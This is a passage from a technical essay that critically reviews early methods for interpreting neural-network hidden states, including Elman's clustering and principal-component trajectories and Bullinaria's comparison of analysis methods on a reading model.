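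Later work generalized the explanation. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén describe the same grouping by recent symbols in typical recurrent architectures that start with small weights. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* analyses the hidden states as fractals, which are sets with the same kind of structure at every scale, like the bands within bands in the one-unit example.

### How averaging groups words

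All these experiments used the hidden states of individual tokens, but Elman built his tree of word categories from averages over each word type. Plate had warned that averaging could produce categories without learning. The equation for the simple recurrent network shows how this could happen and how large the effect might be.

If the total input to a hidden unit is small, the S-shaped function is nearly a straight line with a slope of ¼. The type average for a word w is then approximately

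m_w ≈ c + ¼(W_w + U p_w)

where W_w is the list of weights from the word's own input unit, U holds the weights from the context units, p_w is the average hidden state just before the word, and c is the same for every word. The difference between two words w and v is

m_w − m_v ≈ ¼[(W_w − W_v) + U(p_w − p_v)]

The first term depends on the words' own codes, and the second on the words that come before them. Suppose the weights are random, with mean 0 and variance s², and there are H hidden units. The expected squared length of the part in square brackets is then about

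H × s² × (2 + |p_w − p_v|²)

The 2 comes from the words' own input weights and is the same for every pair. Only the last part varies systematically, and it is smallest when two words have the same predecessors. In Elman's templates, "cookie" and "bread" both follow "eat", while "plate" follows "break" and "smash", so the type average for "cookie" should be a little closer to that for "bread" than to that for "plate". An untrained network would therefore tend to group words with similar predecessors, and in simple sentences these usually belong to the same category.

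In the earlier estimate for 150 hidden units and weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, the current word contributed 3.0 and the previous word at most about 0.28. Type averages reach that maximum only if each word always follows one particular word. For "cookie" and "plate", the previous word contributes about 0.2, or 7% of the current word's contribution. For two words that each follow four different words equally often, the share is only about 2%, because averaging over more predecessors brings p_w and p_v closer together.

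The first term also varies from pair to pair by about a tenth, because it is a sum of 150 random squares, and this variation is larger than the predecessors' contribution. With these weights, "cookie" would be closer to "bread" than to "plate" only about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. A tree of 29 words might have a few sensible pairs but would probably not reproduce all of Elman's categories.

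A tree isn't very sensitive to such a small effect. Correlating the distances between type averages with the distances between lists of predecessor counts, across all 406 pairs of the 29 words, could reveal a tendency that is hard to see in the tree.

The result also depends heavily on the size of the starting weights, which Elman did not report. If they were twice as large, "cookie" would be closer to "bread" nearly nine times in ten, by the same rough estimate. An untrained control would therefore have to cover several ranges of starting weights.

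Even then, an untrained network could underestimate the effect of averaging in a trained one, because training can increase the context weights. Two results suggest that it did. The scale on Elman's tree goes up to 2.0, whereas random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 would put two type averages only about 0.4 apart (assuming he used Euclidean distance). The better evidence is that the preceding words alone placed the invented word "zog" among the words for people, so the second term in the trained network was large enough to put a word in the right category without the first term.

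### Same predecessors, different successors

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues described two influences on hidden states. The bottom-up influence comes from the letters a network has read, which make its states differ whether or not the differences are useful. The top-down influence comes from error correction, which makes states more alike if they call for similar predictions. In their view, a hidden state reflects both influences because it encodes the association between an input and a prediction. An untrained network has only the bottom-up influence because it has not undergone error correction.

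In most sentences the two influences favour the same groups, because words of one category have similar neighbours on both sides. To tell the influences apart, a researcher needs words with the same predecessors but different successors. Averaging would group these words together, while learning to predict the next word should separate them and move each closer to words with similar successors.

Elman's templates contain one such case. Only nouns for people can come before the intransitive verbs "think", "exist" and "sleep" or before verbs of perception. A new sentence begins after an intransitive verb, while "car", "book" or "rock" comes after a verb of perception. The printed examples of perception verbs are "smell" and "see", but "smell" is the better test because "see" also belongs to another class that can come after nouns for small animals.

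| Verb | Preceding words | Following words | Group in Elman's tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| think, exist, sleep | people | start of a new sentence | think, exist, sleep |
| smell | people | car, book, rock | smell, move, see |
| see | people, small animals | car, book, rock, people, small animals | smell, move, see |
| move | people, small animals, car, book, rock | car, book, rock, or start of a new sentence | smell, move, see |

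In Elman's tree, "smell" joined "move" and "see", which have different predecessors from "smell" but, like it, can come before "car", "book" and "rock". If predecessors alone determined the groups, "smell" should have joined the intransitive verbs. The result favours learning as the explanation, and no other comparison in the tree separates the two explanations as directly.

It is still weak evidence, because it depends on one word in one network. If the network had learned nothing about successors, the four verbs "smell", "think", "exist" and "sleep" would be interchangeable, since they have random codes and the same predecessors. Whenever a tree grouped three of them together and put the fourth elsewhere, the fourth would be "smell" a quarter of the time.

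More words would make the test much stronger. An artificial language could have four verbs of each kind, all with the same predecessors. If the tree then divided the eight verbs into two groups of four, the division would be correct by chance only once in 35 times. Testing several networks, each before and after training, would be better still. A positive result would be easier to interpret than a negative one, because grouping verbs by their predecessors could also help the network predict the next word. For example, the right prediction after "eat" depends on the subject.

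The reverse test uses items with different predecessors but the same successors, such as the letters P and S in the reduced version of Reber's grammar. P always follows V and S never does, yet the two letters shared a group after 100 passes. Context had almost no effect at that stage, so they must have come together because training had made their initially random input weights similar.

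## Elman's principal-component trajectories through sentences

Elman's tree of word categories averages each word's hidden states across contexts, so a word has only one leaf even if its role changes from sentence to sentence. "Window", for example, is the object in "the boy broke the window" and the subject in "the window broke". A tree of individual tokens can separate the two uses, but it doesn't show the order in which the hidden states occurred.

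In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), Elman used these sentences to argue that word categories are only part of grammar. He thought clustering showed the hidden states only indirectly and ignored how the network moves between them, though a state may matter because of the states it can lead to. He therefore used principal components to plot each sentence as a trajectory, the path of the hidden state as the network reads the words. He had proposed the idea in a 1989 conference paper, *Structured Representations and Connectionist Models*, in reply to the claim that the representations in neural networks have no internal structure.

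### Sentences with relative clauses

The sentences in Elman's 1990 experiment had two or three words and a single clause. For the new experiment, Elman wrote a grammar with eight common nouns (boy, girl, cat, dog and their plurals), the names John and Mary, six verbs in singular and plural forms, the word "who" and a full stop. He gives the total as 23 items, but the printed grammar has 24. Each item had a local code, so the network had no direct information about which words were plural or which were verbs.

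Verbs agree with their subjects, as in "boy sees" and "boys see". "Chase" and "feed" require an object, "see" and "hear" can take one, and "walk" and "live" can't. Any common noun can have a relative clause, which complicates both rules. In "dog who boys feed sees girl", "sees" agrees with "dog", four words earlier, and not with "boys". "Feed" has no object after it because its object, "dog", has already appeared. Relative clauses can contain further relative clauses, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear".

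### Staged training and test scores

The network had 70 main hidden units and 70 context units. According to a diagram in Elman's preprint, each word's code passed from 26 input units through a layer of 10 units to the main hidden layer, whose activity passed through a second layer of 10 units to the 26 output units.

The second narrow layer affects how to read the plots because each prediction depends on only ten weighted sums of the 70 hidden activities. A shift in the hidden state that leaves those sums unchanged has no effect on the next prediction, though it can affect later ones through the context units. Such shifts span at least 60 of the 70 dimensions.

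The network failed to learn the task when Elman trained it on the full range of sentences from the start. He then trained it in four phases, each with five passes through 10,000 new sentences. The first phase had only simple sentences. Sentences with relative clauses made up 25% of the second phase, 50% of the third and 75% of the fourth. In the fourth phase, the average sentence had six words and the longest had 16, counting the full stop.

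Elman tested the network on new sentences generated in the same way as the last training set. As in 1990, he compared its outputs with the observed frequencies of the next word after each sentence beginning. The mean cosine was 0.852, an angle of about 32 degrees, compared with 24 degrees in the earlier experiment. The standard deviation was 0.259, and since a cosine can't exceed 1, most predictions must have been better than the mean and a minority much worse.

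Part of this may be due to a flaw in the measure. A sentence beginning such as "boy who chases girls who hear" will rarely occur more than once in 10,000 sentences. When it occurs only once, the observed frequency is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for all the others, even if the grammar allows several.

Elman also reports an error of 0.177, compared with 12.45 before training and 1.92 when all the output units are equally active. The 1.92 baseline is probably too high, because it seems to measure the distance from the actual next word rather than from the probabilities of the possible next words. It equals the sum of the absolute differences between an output of 1/26 on every unit and a target with one active unit (2 × 25/26). If ten next words were equally likely, the same output would differ from the correct probabilities by only 1.23. The trained network's error is far below both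 1.92 and 1.23, if all the errors are on the same scale.

Individual predictions show more clearly what it had learned. After "boy", it predicted singular verbs or "who". After "boy chases" it predicted a noun, and after "boy lives" a full stop. Elman also followed its predictions through "boys who Mary chases feed cats". After "boys who Mary", it predicted a verb that takes an object, since "boys" was waiting to be one. After "chases", it predicted a verb instead of another noun, and the verb agreed with "boys". (Elman writes that it was singular, evidently a slip, since he also says that it agreed with the first noun.)

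### From hidden states to paths

To extract the components, Elman froze the weights, ran the training set through the network and saved the hidden state after every word. He then calculated the 70 principal components of these states. For a chosen sentence, he plotted the position of each successive hidden state on one or two components. His plots cover ten different sentences:

| Property | Components | Sentences | New to the network |
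|---|---|---|---|
| Subject number | 2, against time | boys hear boys; boy hears boys | neither |
| Subject number across a relative clause | 2, against time | boy who boys chase chases boy; boys who boys chase chase boy | both |
| Verb type | 1 and 3 | boy walks; boy sees boy; boy chases boy | not "boy chases boy"; not stated for the others |
| Embedded clauses | 1 and 11 | boy chases boy; boy chases boy who chases boy; boy who chases boy chases boy; boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy | all but the first |

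### Subject number

On the second component, the paths for "boys hear boys" and "boy hears boys" differ slightly after the first word and converge after the verb. Elman's explanation is that the subject's number no longer matters after the verb, so the network does not need to retain it.

There is some doubt about which sentences Elman plotted. *Language as a dynamical system* (Elman, 1995) gives the second sentence as "boy hears boy", and the graph labels in his preprint also include a final "boy". If that is right, the paths met even though the last words differed in number, which would be better evidence that the component tracks the number of the subject and not of just any noun.

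The sentences in the other pair, "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", have the same relative clause, so the network receives identical input for those three words. According to Elman, the paths stay apart throughout the clause and converge at the main verb. If the component reflected the number of the latest noun, the paths would already have met at the embedded "boys".

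A difference between hidden states that lasts through three shared words almost certainly required training. In Kolen's untrained network, three shared letters would have reduced the distance between two hidden states to at most 2% of its original value.

However, the predictions already implied that the hidden states differed, because a network can't predict "chases" after "boy who boys chase" and "chase" after "boys who boys chase" from the same state. The plot also shows that part of the difference lies along a single high-variance direction. It doesn't show how the network represents the grammatical number of two subjects at once, as it must after "boys who Mary", when the next verb must be singular and the main verb plural. One component can't represent both independently, and Elman doesn't identify a component for the embedded subject.

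The convergence at the main verb is also limited to the second component. The hidden states could still differ along the other 69 components, and they probably do somewhat, because the network has just read "chases" in one sentence and "chase" in the other.

### Three verbs

To examine verb types, Elman plotted "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy" on the first and third components. "Boy" was in the upper right as a subject and lower down as an object. The three verbs were in different places on the left. *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) describes a diagonal axis, from top left to bottom right, that encodes whether the verb takes an object.

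Three verbs are too few to establish such an axis. Any three points in a plane that don't lie on one line can be put in any order by measuring how far each lies along a suitable direction. A diagonal with "chases" at one end, "walks" at the other and "sees" in between would therefore exist even if the network had placed the three verbs at random.

The plot also has only one verb of each type, so differences between the verbs could reflect either their types or the particular words. Plotting all six singular verbs would have been an easy way to test the axis on verbs that weren't used to choose it. If the axis reflects verb type, "feeds" should be near "chases", "hears" near "sees", and "lives" near "walks".

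The separation of subjects from objects is even weaker evidence, because an untrained simple recurrent network would also give the two occurrences of "boy" different hidden states. The plot would have to include other nouns to show that the difference was the same for all of them.

### Embedded clauses

The plots of relative clauses are the best known. On the first and eleventh principal components, "boy chases boy" starts in the lower left, moves up and to the left for the verb, and ends near the upper middle. The main clause has roughly this shape in all four plotted sentences. A relative clause repeats the shape further to the left and slightly lower, close to the noun it modifies. In the sentence with two relative clauses, the second is shifted again. Elman reports the same pattern for all sentences of the same grammatical form, but he gives no measurements.

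Elman inferred that the network represents how deeply a clause is embedded by how far the clause's trajectory has shifted. The representation deteriorated after about three levels of embedding. He attributed this to the limited precision of the hidden states, which depends on the number of units and the precision of their activations.

The shift could reflect a clause's position in the sentence rather than its depth. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", deeper clauses also come later, so a state that drifted steadily from the start of the sentence would produce a similar picture. "Boy who chases boy chases boy" is evidence against steady drift, because its main verb comes after the relative clause and Elman describes the main clause as keeping its usual path.

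A fading trace of the word "who" is harder to rule out. Suppose some direction in the hidden layer gains 1 at every "who" and otherwise keeps 70% of its value from one word to the next. In the sentence with two relative clauses, its values are:

| Clause | who | chases | boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First relative clause | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Second relative clause | 1.34 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Each word in the second clause is shifted further than the same word in the first, although the calculation does not count clauses or detect where they end. In "boy who chases boy chases boy", the trace has fallen to 0.34 by the main verb, so the path is most of the way back to its usual position.

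The two explanations make different predictions for "boy who walks chases boy". Its relative clause is one word shorter, so the trace would still be 0.49 at the main verb. If the shift represents depth, the main verb should be in about the same place after either clause. Elman doesn't report this comparison.

The prediction task also does not require the network to distinguish the two relative clauses in Elman's longest sentence, because once a clause at the end of a sentence is under way, the earlier clauses do not affect what can follow. Elman pointed this out and compared it to the graded states of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, which also retained traces of the path although the task did not require them. Depth matters when one clause interrupts another, because the network must then return to the outer subject. Only one of the four sentences has this structure, and both of its verbs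 are "chases" with "boy" as the subject, so a network that had lost the outer subject could still have predicted the right form.

### The contrast with a pushdown stack

Linguists had used sentences with embedded clauses to argue that processing language requires a pushdown stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first one retrieved. A program with a stack could handle "boys who Mary chases feed cats" by storing "plural" when it reaches "who", processing "Mary chases", and then retrieving "plural" to choose "feed". The stored item does not affect how the program processes the inner clause.

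In a simple recurrent network, all the clauses of a sentence share one hidden state. In his 1995 chapter, Elman called this "leaky" recursion because material at one level can affect another. He accepted that this would be a serious defect in a programming language, where one procedure must not change another's variables. But he considered it useful for natural language because a relative clause usually describes the noun outside it.

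Because of the leak, a network of this kind should also handle "the woman saw the boy that heard the man that left" better than "the man the boy the woman saw heard left", where it has to retain each subject across the clauses inside. People find the second sentence harder too. In simulations with Jill Weckerly, Elman found that networks had the same difficulty, but less of it when the meanings of the nouns limited which verbs could go with them. Elman attributed this to such nouns putting the hidden states further apart, which helped the network preserve the information.

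This is a more convincing case for leaky recursion than the trajectories, which are compatible with a stack. A single number can hold one. Let x start at 0. To store "singular", divide x by 3. To store "plural", divide it by 3 and add 2/3. Storing "plural" and then "singular" gives 0.667 and then 0.222. To retrieve the latest item, check whether x is above one half. It isn't, so the item is "singular", and multiplying by 3 restores 0.667, which stands for "plural". (After retrieving a "plural", subtract 2 as well.)

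Each stored item moves x to a new region, so a stack of this kind would also produce shifted paths for embedded clauses. Limited precision would make it fail at some depth, as Elman's network did. Someone who saw only the paths could mistake the stack for a leaky memory, because the outer subject's number changes the position of every state inside the clause. But the predictions inside the clause would be unaffected if the program used only the latest item. To detect a leak that affects predictions, a researcher would have to change the outer subject and see whether the predictions inside the relative clause changed without a grammatical reason.

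Another plot in the 1995 chapter has the same limitation. It shows the hidden state for "burns" on the first two principal components, where it varies with the verb's subject, which could be John, a lion or a museum. Elman compares this to the way "run" means something slightly different for a person and for a dog. But the current hidden state always depends on the previous one, and he acknowledges that these simulations made no use of the variation.

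Elman's broader proposal, that a hidden state always reflects a word in its context, doesn't depend on how the stack question is answered. In the 1991 paper he compared words to the numbers in a lock's combination. Each number moves the lock into a new state, and its effect depends on the numbers before it, but no number is physically present in the lock when it opens.

### Choosing components after the fact

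Elman plotted the eigenvalues of all 70 components but gave no percentages for the ones he used. The eleventh can account for at most 9% of the variance, because each of the ten before it accounts for at least as much, and its true share is probably much smaller. A component with a small share can still be important, but apart from the first component, the plots of embedded clauses show little of the variation among hidden states. The method can also fail altogether when variance is spread across many components, as John Bullinaria found when he applied it to a network for reading aloud.

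Elman found the relevant components by inspecting the trajectories. In 1991 he wrote that the role of the second component became apparent after he had examined the trajectories along various dimensions. The 1993 paper describes the planes as "chosen to illustrate the factor of interest". Seventy components give 2,415 possible pairs, and he does not report in either paper how many he tried.

With 70 components to choose from, one can seem to represent a property by chance. The grammar has six singular nouns, counting the names, and four plural ones. If their order along a component were random, the singular and plural nouns would separate completely in 2 of 210 cases, or about 1%. Across 70 independent components, the chance of at least one such separation is about 49%. Elman's plots of grammatical number also compare only two sentences at a time, which nearly any component would separate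 to some extent.

The objection applies less to the second component than to the eleventh. The chance that one of the first two components would separate the ten nouns by accident is only about 2%, so a search that started with the largest components would have been unlikely to find an accidental separation, but it still needed a measurement across all the nouns.

Half of the plotted sentences were new to the network, which is good evidence that the paths are not peculiar to memorised sentences. But Elman could see the new sentences' paths when he chose what to plot, so they don't test the components. He could have tested a component by choosing it using one set of sentences and then measuring how well it separated singular from plural subjects in another. All ten sentences use "boy" or "boys" as their only noun, which Elman chose to keep differences between words from obscuring differences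 in grammar. This leaves open whether sentences with "cats" or "Mary" would follow the same paths.

Elman also did not alter a hidden state to see how the network's prediction would change. He could have taken the state after "boy who boys chase", moved it along the second component to the position for a plural subject, and let the network continue. If its prediction changed from "chases" to "chase", the component would be part of how the network produces agreement. If the prediction stayed the same, the component would only correlate with number, and the information about number in the ten sums that determine the output would have to come from elsewhere.

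### A thousand sentences and a failed network

The 1993 paper partly addresses these objections. Elman redrew paths from 1991 and also plotted the hidden states from 1,000 randomly chosen sentences on three components. Two of the components together represented depth of embedding, and the third represented number. He drew the same kind of plot for a network that had received the full range of sentences from the start and failed to learn the task.

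The failed network's states were noisier and less clearly organised, without the sharp distinctions for number, verb type and embedding. Since both networks had the same architecture and grammar, these alone can't explain the organisation in the successful one. No plot in the 1991 paper compares a successful network with a failed one.

The comparison depends on how Elman chose the components for the failed network, which he doesn't explain. Each network has its own components, so the second component of one need not correspond to the second component of another. If he picked three informative components for the successful network and used the components with the same ranks for the failed one, the failed network's plot might look disorganised even if its other components represented grammatical number well. The failed network did represent number to some extent, since it sometimes matched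 the main subject with the main verb across several relative clauses, although it made mistakes on subjects and verbs that were much closer together. Elman could have avoided choosing components by predicting the subject's number from all 70 hidden-unit activations in each network and testing the predictions on new sentences.

Elman attributed the failure to interactions among the sources of variation. In complex sentences, number, verb type and depth of embedding together affect the next word, sometimes over long distances. Simple sentences let the network learn categories, number and verb type first, and these constrain what it learns later.

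He also produced this effect in another simulation without changing the sentences. He gave the network the full range of sentences from the start but reset its context units to 0.5 after every third or fourth word. In later phases he lengthened the interval between resets, and finally he stopped resetting the units. The first phase needed 12 passes instead of five, but the final performance was as good as with staged sentences.

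Elman also writes in the 1993 paper that if the same sentences are run through the network before training, the hidden states have "no discernible structure". He shows no plot, and the remark is hard to reconcile with Servan-Schreiber and colleagues' earlier finding of an orderly tree in an untrained network. The most likely explanation is that he was looking for number and embedding, and groups based on the latest words would not stand out in a plot designed to show grammar.

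### Where the paths merge

The closest link between a trajectory and a network's behaviour comes from an earlier and less successful experiment. Harris and Elman (1989), in *Representing Variable Information with Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network with 40 hidden units on 72 versions of a short story. In each version, one character asks another of the opposite sex to go to a shop or restaurant, and they discuss something they see there. At nine points in the story, the next word is a pronoun, such as "he" or "her", and the right choice depends on which character came first.

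The network learned the fixed words almost perfectly, but it predicted the right pronoun significantly better than the wrong one in only three of the nine places where a pronoun appeared. In all three, the last clue to the character's gender was either the current word or the one before it.

Harris and Elman plotted two versions of the story on the first two components, one beginning "Laura asked John" and the other "Ralph asked Mary". The paths were furthest apart just after the second name and stayed apart through the first pronoun, which the network predicted well. They began to come together after "wanted to go to a" and were identical by the start of the next sentence. The next pronoun separated them, and they merged again at the name of the object. After another pronoun they stayed apart into the third sentence, where the network again predicted well.

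In this plot, the paths were separate where Harris and Elman report that the network succeeded, and they merged where it lost track of gender. The 1991 plots include only sentences that the network handled well, so they can't show whether a missing difference goes with a wrong prediction. The evidence is still limited, because Harris and Elman followed only two versions and used two components. States that coincide on those components may differ on others, although the poor predictions suggest that any remaining difference was of little use.

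Their paper also contains a cluster tree that avoids Plate's objection to averages. They calculated each word's effect on the hidden layer from its input weights, without any context. Male names, female names, places and objects formed separate groups.

Harris and Elman concluded that the network connects a pronoun to the current hidden state, not directly to an earlier name, so every hidden state between the name and the pronoun has to carry a trace of the gender. They doubted that people choose pronouns this way. They also suggested training a network first on dependencies between neighbouring words and adding longer ones later, much as Elman did in 1991.

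### Random walks and smooth curves

A smooth path on principal components can appear in data that contain no pattern. In a random walk, each position is the previous position plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that the first few components of a long walk in many dimensions account for most of its variance. Plotted on any two of its components, the walk forms a Lissajous curve, a smooth loop or arc produced by combining two regular oscillations.

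A random walk accumulates its steps, so positions close together in time are close in space, and positions far apart in time are usually far apart in space. The direction of greatest variance therefore runs roughly from the beginning of the walk to its end. The position follows half a cosine wave along this first principal component, a full wave along the second, one and a half waves along the third, and so on. The variance of component k is proportional to 1/k², so the first accounts for about 61% of the total, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. Plotted on the first two components, the walk forms an arc that a researcher could easily mistake for a meaningful path.

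Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein wrote about plots of a network's weights during training, where each update slightly changes the previous weights. Neuroscientists face a related problem with recordings of brain activity. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a comment on a study by Maxwell Shinn, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that methods like principal-component analysis optimise particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

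The artefact is unlikely to explain Elman's trajectories. Each new word moves the hidden state a considerable distance, and the influence of earlier words fades unless the network has learned to preserve it, so the state doesn't accumulate steps over a long period. It also returns to similar regions whenever similar words recur, whereas a random walk in many dimensions keeps moving away from where it started.

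Elman also calculated his components from the whole training set. If he used the last of his training sets, that was about 60,000 hidden states from 10,000 sentences, so the few states in a plotted sentence had almost no influence on the axes. The problem would be a much greater concern if the components were calculated from one long passage, in a network whose state changed only slightly with each word. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein extend their analysis to random walks that are pulled towards a central point, so a limited amount of forgetting doesn't remove the problem.

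A milder version of the concern applies to the plots of embedded clauses. Anything that changes gradually during a sentence, such as the fading trace of "who", can look like a systematic shift, even though the state jumps with every word. The lines joining the hidden states after successive words can add to the impression of smooth movement, but the network passes through none of the points between those states.

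## Five methods compared on one reading network

Elman never tested whether his networks' predictions depended on the components he plotted. A researcher can check this directly in a network with one hidden layer and no recurrent connections, because the output weights specify exactly how the output layer combines the hidden activities. Bullinaria (1994), in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, used such a network to compare four standard statistical methods with the output weights.

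### A version of NETtalk with 300 hidden units

Bullinaria's network was a modified NETtalk that learned to read 2,998 one-syllable words aloud. Its window had 13 letter positions, each with 26 input units, one for each letter. Its output layer had two sets of 38 units, with one unit per phoneme in each set, so the targets contained no articulatory features.

NETtalk needed training data in which someone had already matched each letter with a sound, but Bullinaria's training program found the matches itself. Each letter could produce up to two output symbols. For a word like "huge", the program compared every way of spreading the sounds over the four letters with the network's current output, then trained the network on the closest one. Regular matches occurred in many words, so training gradually settled on them, even from random starting weights.

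The trained network pronounced all the training words correctly, including the irregular ones, and 98.8% of 166 invented words. Bullinaria gave it 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as the task required, because he wanted to simulate brain damage and needed a network that would get worse gradually as he damaged it.

### "Give" among the long i's

The training words produced 12,744 hidden states, one for each letter of each word. Bullinaria averaged the states for each of the 65 main letter-to-sound correspondences and clustered the averages by Euclidean distance. Vowels, consonants and silent letters formed separate groups, as he had expected. Clustering by the sum of absolute differences between activities gave a similar tree.

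He then clustered the hidden states for the letter i in a sample of individual words. Most words were near others with the same vowel sound, but "give" was beside "gibe", among words with a long i, and "pint" was beside "tint", among words with a short i. The long-i words "bind", "find", "kind" and "mind" were also on the branch for short i. The network still pronounced all these words correctly.

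The misplaced words are spelled similarly to their neighbours. "Give" and "gibe" differ by one letter, as do "pint" and "tint", so the input codes within each pair are very close. A hidden layer tends to preserve that closeness even without training, so the tree is probably an accurate record of the distances. Readers would be misled only if they assumed that the network pronounces the nearest words alike.

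Bullinaria pointed out that the network doesn't use Euclidean distance. Its output units respond to particular weighted sums of the hidden activities. With two sets of 38 output units, at most 76 of the 300 dimensions can affect the output, but Euclidean distance gives the other 224 or more equal weight.

He also thought that clustering made little sense here because the distances were nearly equal, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6 for the averages, and 3.8 and 0.8 for the individual words. This argument is weaker. A narrow spread makes small forks unreliable, because slight changes in the distances can rearrange them, but it doesn't rule out real groups higher in the tree. If the 65 averages formed two groups of about equal size, with every distance 3.5 within a group and 4.5 between groups, the groups would be completely distinct, but the distances would still have a mean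 of about 4.0 and a standard deviation of only 0.5.

### Principal components and multidimensional scaling

Principal component analysis worked poorly on this network. The first three components accounted for 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, so a three-dimensional plot would have left out about 76% of it. Bullinaria wrote that Elman had used the method successfully, but that here the variance was spread over too many components.

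Multidimensional scaling, his third method, places one dot per item on a page rather than finding directions in the hidden layer. It moves the dots little by little until the order of the distances between them, from the closest pair to the furthest, matches the order in the hidden layer as well as possible. Only the order counts, so if three words are 3, 4 and 6 apart in the hidden layer, a plot that puts them 3, 5 and 5.5 apart is a perfect fit.

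Bullinaria measured how well each plot of the 65 averages correlated with the original distances:

| Plot | Correlation with the original distances |
|---|---|
| Multidimensional scaling, one dimension | 0.50 |
| Multidimensional scaling, two dimensions | 0.82 |
| Multidimensional scaling, three dimensions | 0.88 |
| First two principal components | 0.56 |

Scaling fits better in two dimensions partly because it can adjust 130 coordinates to match 2,080 distances, while principal component analysis only chooses two directions and must place every item along them. However, a researcher can add a new word to a component plot without moving the others.

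The scaling plot helped explain some oddities in the tree, such as why the letter k pronounced /k/ had ended up among the silent letters. It also placed exception words at the edge of their group, as near as possible to the regular words they resembled. With more points the fit became worse, and words close together in the hidden layer often appeared far apart on the plot. Bullinaria considered it dangerous to base detailed predictions on such a plot, because nobody could tell which of the lost information mattered.

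### Discriminant analysis with random labels

A two-dimensional plot might show a single distinction even when it can't show the whole hidden layer. Bullinaria chose the distinction between the long and short sounds of i and applied canonical discriminant analysis, which Christiansen and Chater later used on recurrent networks.

Discriminant analysis divides the variance along a direction into a part between groups and a part within them, and picks the direction with the largest share between groups. If two long-i words have the values 0 and 2 along some direction, and two short-i words have 6 and 8, the total variance is 10. The group averages are 1 and 7, so the variance between groups is 9 and the variance within them is 1. The share between groups, which Bullinaria wrote as B/S, is 0.9. A share of 1 means that the words within each group all have the same value.

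With 160 words, B/S was 1.0000. Bullinaria then assigned the same words to two groups at random, and B/S was again 1.0000.

Three points in a plane, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), show why. The second coordinate separates the third point from the other two, the first coordinate separates the second point, and the sum of the coordinates separates the first. Every labelling works because two dimensions are enough for three points. In the same way, 300 dimensions nearly always contain a direction that separates 160 points by label, whatever the labels are.

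Adding more words reduced the problem but didn't remove it:

| Words | Labels | Source of the direction | B/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | real | discriminant analysis | 1.00 |
| 160 | random | discriminant analysis | 1.00 |
| 511 | real | discriminant analysis | 0.98 |
| 511 | random | discriminant analysis | 0.61 |
| 511 | random | stepwise adjustment | 0.49 |
| 14,766 | real | discriminant analysis | 0.83 |
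| 14,766 | real | stepwise adjustment | 0.73 |

The 0.61 for random labels is very close to the value expected by chance. With two groups, discriminant analysis is equivalent to a regression that predicts the label from the hidden units, so Soch's formula for the expected R² applies. For 300 units and 511 words, it gives 300/510, or 0.59. The 0.98 for the real labels is far higher, so the hidden layer does distinguish the two sounds. But the direction Bullinaria found did not correctly sort new invented words, even when the network pronounced them correctly.

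He therefore generated 14,766 words and invented words to define the direction more precisely. With this many, chance would give a B/S of only 0.02. The analysis reached 0.83, but the two groups overlapped, with 43% of the words in the range where both sounds occurred. Bullinaria attributed the overlap to the fact that discriminant analysis is designed to make each group compact, whereas training only has to get each word onto the correct side of a boundary, however widely the words on that side are scattered.

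His next attempt dropped the requirement for compact groups. He adjusted the direction step by step until it classified all 14,766 words correctly. The network's output should then have been least decisive for words near the boundary, but the correlation was very poor. The same procedure found a direction that perfectly sorted the 511 training words into randomly assigned groups. That's almost guaranteed for points in general position, since 300 adjustable weights and a threshold can produce more than 99.9% of all possible labellings of 511 such points.

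### Projection on the output weights

Bullinaria's last and simplest method used an output unit's weights as the direction and its threshold as the zero point, since each output unit computes a weighted sum of the hidden activities. A word's position along this direction is the total input that the unit passes through its S-shaped function. Plotting the position for long i against the position for short i puts the long-i words in one quadrant, the short-i words in another, and words with other sounds in a third.

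The 38 directions were nearly perpendicular, with a mean angle of 84 degrees and a standard deviation of 5. Two random directions in 300 dimensions are usually within a few degrees of perpendicular, so these angles aren't evidence of an orderly arrangement. They do make the plots easier to read, since moving a word along one direction hardly changes its position on the others.

B/S was 0.72 on the line between the two sounds. The network's own directions therefore scored lower than the 0.83 from discriminant analysis, so a high B/S is not evidence that an analyst has found the direction the network uses.

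The plots also led to predictions about reading. Common words should be far from the boundaries because they get more training, and rare words with irregular spellings should be nearest. If words near a boundary take longer to read aloud, people should be slowest on rare exceptions, faster on regular words that resemble exceptions, and fastest on fully regular words. Bullinaria reported that these predictions were fairly accurate.

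He also damaged the network in six ways. In the clearest case, he multiplied all the weights and thresholds by the same factor between 0 and 1. As the factor fell, the hidden activities drifted towards 0.5 and all the words moved towards the same corner of the plot, along almost parallel paths. The words nearest a boundary crossed it first, so the first errors were mostly on rare exceptions. These errors tended to be regularisations, such as rhyming "pint" with "mint". People with surface dyslexia, an acquired reading disorder, make this kind of error. Four other kinds of damage had similar effects. The sixth, limiting the maximum size of the weights, did not, because it moved some words much further than others.

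Bullinaria concluded that projection on the output weights was the best way to view his model's hidden layer, and that none of the four standard methods was reliable. His conclusion is convincing for predicting which words are close to an error. But the projection always agrees with the output because it is the output before the final S-shaped function is applied. It can't show how the hidden layer arrives at the right sums, or whether the network treats two words alike for the same reason. The clusters of "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint" give some evidence about that, even though they are a poor guide to pronunciation.

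### Spare units and recurrent connections

The large hidden layer caused some of the trouble. With 30 units, roughly the number the task required, random labels on 511 words would have given a B/S of about 0.06 instead of 0.59. With NETtalk's 80 units, they would have given 0.16. A smaller layer might also have concentrated the variance in fewer components. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had found a similar effect of size with clustering, since their groups matched the nodes of Reber's grammar with three hidden units but not with 15. Bullinaria didn't repeat the comparison on a smaller network, so his results are weak evidence of how well the standard methods work on one. The mismatch between the best-separating direction and the output is a more general problem, because it persisted with 14,766 words, where chance had almost no effect.

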